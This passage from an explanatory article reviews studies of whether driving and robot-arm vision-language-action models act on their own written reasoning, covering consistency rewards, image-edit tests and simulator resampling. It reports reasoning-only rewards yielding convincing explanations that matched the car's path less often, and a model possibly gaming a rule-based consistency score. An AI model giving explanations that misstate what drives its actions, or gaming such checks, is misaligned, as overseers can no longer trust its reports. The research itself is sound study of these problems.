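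Another of the study's experiments does hold the road constant. Manalu and colleagues used an image editor to remove the object the model had given as the reason for its action, then had the model write new text and compute a new path. They did this for 157 objects named by Alpamayo-1.5, 164 named by Alpamayo-R1 and 104 named by AutoVLA. In all the cases they evaluated, the new text no longer mentioned the removed object, but the path didn't always change to match the text. In one example, Alpamayo-1.5's text changed from a nudge to the right, around a stopped truck, to a nudge to the left, away from a vehicle entering from the right, while the path stayed about the same. A curve in the road can't explain this, because both paths were on the same road. Manalu and colleagues don't report how often such mismatches occurred.

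### How much the architecture explains

AutoVLA produces words and movement in one sequence, and its words match its path about 90 per cent of the time. In the Alpamayo models, which use a separate expert for movement, they match about half the time. This comparison is only weak evidence that the separate expert causes the mismatch.

AutoVLA and Alpamayo have different backbones and training recordings. AutoVLA writes several steps of reasoning, while Alpamayo writes a brief explanation. Zhou and colleagues produced AutoVLA's training texts with a larger model that received the recorded driving action as a hint, which should make the texts fit the paths closely. NVIDIA's automatic labelling also used the recorded trajectory, so the labelling method is probably not the main difference.

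The navigation instruction may matter more. If AutoVLA's prompt contains "Turn Left", the model can copy "left" into its reasoning and also steer left, without using the reasoning to steer. Editing the reasoning would leave the instruction in place, so the model could still steer left. This would fit AutoVLA's results, in which the reasoning and the driving often agree but the driving depends only modestly on the reasoning. To run the model on PhysicalAI-AV, Manalu and colleagues had to derive instructions for its scenes, using AutoVLA's own procedure. Repeating the agreement test with a neutral or misleading instruction would show how much of the 89 per cent agreement depends on the instruction.

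The two Alpamayo models provide the most direct evidence that the connection alone doesn't determine how strongly the text affects the path. They share an architecture, yet negating the decision moved the path by 3.1 per cent in Alpamayo-R1 and 18.3 per cent in Alpamayo-1.5. Agreement on direction did not improve. If Manalu and colleagues are right that only the later training differs, that training increased the path's response to the text about sixfold.

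A model can have a stop-gradient and still use the content of its text. Both Alpamayo models block the expert's gradients, yet Alpamayo-1.5 reacted far more to changes in meaning than ORION, whose language model learns from errors in the path. The models differ in too many other ways for this to establish that a stop-gradient increases text dependence.

### NVIDIA's reward for consistency

*Alpamayo-R1* describes a reward that, unlike the token and flow losses, depends on whether the movement matches the model's written reasoning. A program converts the predicted trajectory into simple actions, such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", then parses the text for the intended behaviour. The reward is 1 if speed and steering both match, and 0 if either doesn't match or the text can't be parsed.

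NVIDIA tested this reward on a version of the model with half a billion parameters:

| Training | Reasoning grade (0 to 5) | Consistency | Average path error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded examples only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m |
| With a reward for good reasoning | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m |
| With rewards for reasoning and consistency | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m |
| With a safety reward as well | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m |

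Rewarding only the reasoning improved the text but made it match the car's path less often. Another AI model judged the reasoning by comparing it with a reference explanation, without seeing the path the driving model then produced. A passenger reading the improved explanations would have found them more convincing.

Adding the consistency reward raised the match to 0.85, well above the roughly 50 per cent that Manalu and colleagues found. The figures don't conflict, because Manalu and colleagues didn't test the smaller model, and the Alpamayo-R1 they tested had no reinforcement learning. NVIDIA's score also covers both speed and steering, and it can detect a temporary nudge that the endpoint test would miss.

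But NVIDIA's figure has its own weaknesses. The same rules determine both the training reward and the final score, so the model may have learned to satisfy them in ways a human reader wouldn't count as agreement. Because unreadable text scores 0, some of the gain could come from more standardised sentences. It is also unclear which trajectory the program scored. *Alpamayo-R1* explains that the discrete trajectory tokens make reinforcement learning easier, but the car follows the action expert's path. If the program scored the tokens, 0.85 describes how well the text matches a movement the car doesn't execute.

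Even a perfect consistency score would not show whether the model's actions depend on its written reasoning. An experimenter could test this by editing the half-billion-parameter model's reasoning both before and after the consistency training and measuring how much its actions change.

### Better paths with less consistent reasoning

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues examined whether training that improves a car's path also improves its reasoning in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (July 2026). They compared Alpamayo before and after reinforcement learning on 200 samples, and an annotator judged whether each explanation fitted the scene. The path often became more accurate even when the explanation was no better, and sometimes when it was worse.

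They also trained their own planner and had Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, check five links in each output, from the camera image through the reasoning to the path. On about 20,000 scenes from Germany, training only for an accurate path reduced the average error from 6.12 to 4.17 metres. The share of outputs with all five links intact rose from 27.7 to 43.4 per cent, so accuracy and consistency can improve together. But a different reward, which favoured reasoning that helped to predict the final answer, reduced the error to 5.55 metres while the share fell to 25.0 per cent. Rewarding consistent links directly produced the highest share, 61.4 per cent, with an error of 4.32 metres, slightly larger than when training for the path alone.

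These checks measure agreement between text and path, and Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that a model could pass all of them while computing its path without the text. They also edited hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 scenes. Alpamayo-1.5's text was appropriate to the hazard in 16.9 per cent of cases and its path in 15.4 per cent, but both were appropriate and consistent with each other in only 4.6 per cent. The planner trained for consistency reached 7.6 per cent, or about two more scenes. In one scene with a cyclist, Alpamayo-1.5 produced text stating that the car would yield, but a path that steered without slowing down.

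## A π0 that writes correct plans and makes wrong movements

A mismatch between text and movement is easier to see in a robot arm than in a car. A gripper ends up holding either the soup or the cheese, for example, while whether a car's path counts as "left" can depend on a bend in the road. In *Do What You Say* (October 2025, revised January 2026), Yilin Wu and colleagues at NVIDIA, Carnegie Mellon University and two other universities describe a version of π0 with this mismatch. Its written plans were 100 per cent correct on familiar tasks, and most of its failures came from movements that didn't carry out the plan.

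### How the model alternates between text and movement

The original π0 writes no text, so Wu and colleagues fine-tuned it on simulated LIBERO demonstrations with added plans. The fine-tuned model writes the whole plan, the finished steps, and the next step, such as "pick up the alphabet soup". It then produces a special token that switches to the action module, which generates movements until another special token switches the model back to writing. As in π0.5, one written subtask can cover many action chunks.

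Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the plans in the training data. Its prompt told it to derive the steps from the task's goal alone and to use the video only to find when each step ended. For "put both the alphabet soup and the butter in the basket", the plan mostly restates the instruction as four steps. A perfect score on such plans is therefore less impressive than it sounds, though the trained model still has to work out from the images which steps are done.

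Given that instruction, the model correctly writes that it needs to pick up the soup, but the arm grasps the cream cheese. The training recordings included soup with cream cheese and cream cheese with butter, but not soup with butter, and the test started from object layouts that also appeared in training. The arm may have repeated a reach that was right for one of the familiar tasks, although Wu and colleagues don't trace the cause of this error.

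### Why the losses allow the wrong object

As with π0.5, the training loss adds a cross-entropy loss on the text to a flow-matching loss on the movement, here with equal weight. Neither loss measures whether the movement matches the model's own words.

The movement loss also depends on distance, not on which object the gripper reaches. Suppose the soup stands at 0.6 on the sideways axis, the cream cheese at 0.5, and the table is empty at 0.7. At the start of denoising, a network that steers the gripper toward the cheese has a velocity error of −0.1, and one that steers it toward the empty spot has an error of +0.1. The squared error is 0.01 in both cases, so training penalises them equally, even though grasping the cheese makes the sentence false and closing on empty air is only a clumsy attempt to do what it says.

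In this example, training would at least push the movement towards the soup, because the demonstrator took it. A new combination of objects has no demonstration, so the model has to generalise from demonstrations of other combinations.

Wu and colleagues write down the term that is missing:

L_align = −E[R(o, ℓ̂)],

where ℓ̂ is the written subtask, o is the sequence of observations that follows the movement, and R rewards outcomes that fulfil the subtask. They don't train on it. The gradient would have to pass through the physics of the scene and the random sampling of actions, and no simple formula for R can tell whether a picture shows the soup in the gripper.

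### A clumsy attempt or a different goal

How the movement fails matters a great deal to an observer. If the arm reaches for the soup and drops it, the sentence was still a good guide to where the arm would go, but if the arm smoothly takes the cheese instead, the sentence was misleading.

Wu and colleagues describe both failures and show examples, but they don't count them separately. The model failed 41 of 500 trials on ten tasks it was trained on, with 50 trials per task. Seventeen of those failures came from one task, putting two moka pots on a stove. Either pot fits the words "moka pot", so confusing the two can't explain these failures, and clumsy handling is the more likely cause. The cream cheese error is clearly a case of confusing objects. The simulator tracks every object's position, so a log of what the gripper held after each subtask would have distinguished the two failures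 in most cases.

### Ten attempts in a simulator

The remedy, which Wu and colleagues call SEAL, needs no further training. After the model writes a subtask, it generates ten candidate action sequences, each in its own copy of the simulated scene. It needs the simulator because a subtask takes several chunks of actions, and the model needs new camera images to compute each chunk. When a candidate finishes, GPT-4o, a vision-language model from OpenAI, receives the written subtask, an image from the start of the task and images of the outcome. It then checks whether the outcome fulfils the subtask, and the robot executes the first sequence that passes.

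These are the average success rates for models trained on the largest dataset, LIBERO-100:

| Test | π0 without plans | Model that writes plans | With ten candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 85% | 89% | 97% |
| Reworded instructions | 73% | 86% | 95% |
| Objects described differently | 72% | 81% | 91% |
| Other objects added or replaced | 84% | 91% | 98% |
| New background and camera position | 28% | 25% | 45% |
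| New combinations of familiar skills | 16% | 38% | 53% |

The 8-point gain on familiar tasks should be about 6 points, because the plan-writing model's ten task results average 91 per cent, not the printed 89. With a medium-sized training set, success rose from 86 to 94 per cent, and these averages match the task results.

In their abstract, Wu and colleagues report a gain of up to 15 per cent over prior work on new combinations. The 15-point gain is over their own plan-writing model, which follows an earlier training recipe. SEAL beat V-GPS, an earlier method that chooses actions using a learned estimate of their value, by 37 points.

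The plan-writing model did better than plain π0 with reworded instructions but slightly worse with a new camera position. One plausible reason is that a plan can name the soup correctly without specifying where it is from an unfamiliar angle. But Wu and colleagues report the 100 per cent plan accuracy only for familiar tasks, so some failures in the altered tests may have started with a wrong plan.

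SEAL's main drawback is that it needs a simulator. In these experiments, the robot acted in the same simulator that SEAL used to predict outcomes, so the predictions were essentially perfect. A real robot would need a learned model of its surroundings or a detailed digital copy of them, and either would produce some wrong predictions. Wu and colleagues did not test the method on a physical robot.

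The average computing time per step rises from 147 milliseconds with one candidate to 347 milliseconds with ten. The average does not show that each GPT-4o query, which runs in the background, takes 7 to 10 seconds. GPT-4o also misjudges some outcomes, especially when the gripper hides the object or barely touches it. It checks the outcome against the model's plan, so if the plan is wrong, it would approve the wrong movement.

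### What resampling reveals

When resampling succeeds, the model must already have been able to produce the right movement, even if a single attempt usually fails. Suppose the arm reaches for the soup in one attempt out of five. Ten independent attempts will include at least one reach for the soup with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent.

The results for new combinations show that this isn't always so. For cream cheese with tomato sauce, selecting from ten candidates raised success from 30 to 82 per cent. For milk with butter, it raised success only from 0 to 4 per cent, probably because good movements were very rare. With the smallest training set, selection didn't help with new combinations (18 per cent without it and 16 with it).

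Soup with butter falls in between. It succeeds 42 per cent of the time without selection and 60 per cent with it. If the task had four equally hard steps with independent errors, a 42 per cent success rate would mean that each step succeeds about 80 per cent of the time. At least one of ten attempts at each step would then almost always succeed, and a perfect verifier would bring the overall success rate close to 100 per cent. The actual 60 per cent suggests that nearly every attempt fails in some situations, or that GPT-4o often chose badly.

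Resampling doesn't show that the written plan guided the good attempts. An action module might ignore the text and take the soup half the time and the cheese half the time. With ten attempts and a perfect verifier, the robot would still almost always take the item named in its plan. Text-action agreement and text dependence would both be close to 100 per cent for the whole system, because the verifier reads the text, even though the action module's own text dependence would be zero. Measuring the module's text dependence would require editing the plan and running the model without a verifier.

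Wu and colleagues use "faithfulness" to mean that the text matches the outcome, while Foutter and colleagues use it to mean that the text reflects the process that selects the action.

### Does the pattern hold for other robots?

*From Intention to Execution* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested several models on 50 simulated tasks and scored each attempt in three stages. The "intention" counts as correct if the gripper comes close to the right object at any moment. The other two stages record whether the robot grasps the object and whether it completes the task.

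| Model | Approached the right object | Grasped it | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, fine-tuned | 84.5% | 54.4% | 30.4% |
| Magma | 85.4% | 46.5% | 21.6% |
| SpatialVLA | 69.6% | 41.3% | 21.5% |

All three models reach the right place much more often than they complete the task. SpatialVLA and Magma generate their actions autoregressively, so this gap can occur without a separate action expert. The rates in the first column are inflated, though, because they include trials in which the gripper only passes the right object on its way to another.

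In one task, Fang and colleagues replaced "carrot" with a phrase about a rabbit's favourite vegetable and put a toy bunny on the table. Indirect descriptions and distractors had each caused almost no attempts at the wrong object on their own, but together they caused many, especially in the fine-tuned π0. Across all tasks that combined them, this model approached the right object only 38.9 per cent of the time.

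Experiments on a physical arm produced many more errors of this kind. In *Spa-Bench*, Tien-Smith, Pidden and Potamias (2026) gave robots instructions such as "place the third object from the left in the bowl". They repeated some trials with the same scene and required movement, but with a direct instruction that required no spatial reasoning. The three policies that completed all the tests succeeded in 40.7 to 52.0 per cent of trials with unfamiliar spatial combinations, and in 81.7 to 89.2 per cent of the matched trials with direct instructions. The robots could usually make the movement, so many of the failures came from choosing the wrong target or, in the counting tasks, from not moving at all.

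In *Distilling Instructions into Weights* (2026), a policy told to put a cube to the right of a bowl went for the wrong object first in all 16 attempts. On another task, which involved a cube and then a banana, directly editing the policy's weights to correct its reading of the instruction raised success from 27 to 106 out of 128 trials. Such a large gain suggests that the policy already had the necessary motor skill.

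Other studies find nearly every mixture of the two failures:

- In *APT* (2026), π0.5 failed all 20 trials of a test that chained tasks together. In 12 trials it did the wrong subtask or switched at the wrong time, and in 8 it confused the target. None of the failures was physical.
- *Learning to Move Before Learning to Do* (2026) attributes about 75 per cent of failures to smooth movements towards the wrong goal and 25 per cent to poor execution.
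- *HumanoidToolBench* (2026) reports that GR00T N1.7 touched the right tool first in 87.3 per cent of episodes but completed the task in only 36.0 per cent.
- *Agentic Scene Policies* (2025) describes π0.5 hovering around the correct object without grasping it.

Much of this variation probably comes from the tests. Tests with hard-to-use tools expose clumsiness, while tests that pair an easy grasp with a difficult description expose confusion about the target. Researchers also classify failures differently. In *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101*, Yu and Qiu (2026) found that unstable execution was the main problem for π0.5 and three other policies on a cheap, imprecise arm. But they count it as a semantic failure when a robot tries to carry an object it has failed to grasp, while others might call that clumsiness.

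A single robot can also have both problems. In *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment* (2026), a conventionally trained policy approached a wrong or similar-looking object 17 times, repeated a memorised path 15 times, failed to grasp an object 15 times and dropped one 12 times. A training method that aligns language with action reduced the wrong-object failures from 17 to 1, but drops rose to 13 because more successful grasps gave the robot more chances to drop something.

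These studies compare the movement with the person's instruction, so they support Wu and colleagues' finding about execution more than the one about plans. *Achieve What You Imagined (2026)* does compare a model's actions with its own plan, although the plan is a video. During training, the share of generated videos showing the task succeeding rose from 18 to 50 per cent, while the share of the actions' predicted outcomes showing success stayed between 6 and 13 per cent.

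### Agreement without a simulator

Two later methods avoid simulating every candidate. In *Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning*, Kwok, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a verifier to score how well an action fits the camera image and the person's instruction. The verifier can rank candidates without predicting their outcomes, but it checks whether an action follows the instruction, not whether it matches the robot's own written plan.

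In *From Reasoning to Action*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained the model's actions to match its text instead. Their model writes a numerical description of its next movement, which a program can compare with the action. For each training scene, they drew eight samples of starting noise, turned each into an action chunk, and rewarded the chunks that best matched the written movement and the expected position of the gripper. A small network learned to choose noise that produces such chunks, while the action expert's weights stayed fixed. At run time, the robot needs only one sample.

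This raised agreement between the written and actual gripper state from 69.8 to 91.8 per cent and cut average position error from 0.40 to 0.17 centimetres. The expert itself didn't change, so it must already have been able to produce the better-matching movements from some starting noise, as in the successful cases of resampling. Task success improved much less, from 47.5 to 51.8 per cent on one benchmark and from 73.5 to 75.5 per cent on another.

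Zhang and colleagues also found that the model's descriptions became unreliable after the robot made a mistake, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, a more capable OpenAI model, correct them. On a flower-insertion task, the corrections raised the success rate from 24 to 52 per cent without the agreement training and from 26 to 66 per cent with it. The action expert was therefore responding usefully to the text, and the model's own descriptions had been limiting its performance.
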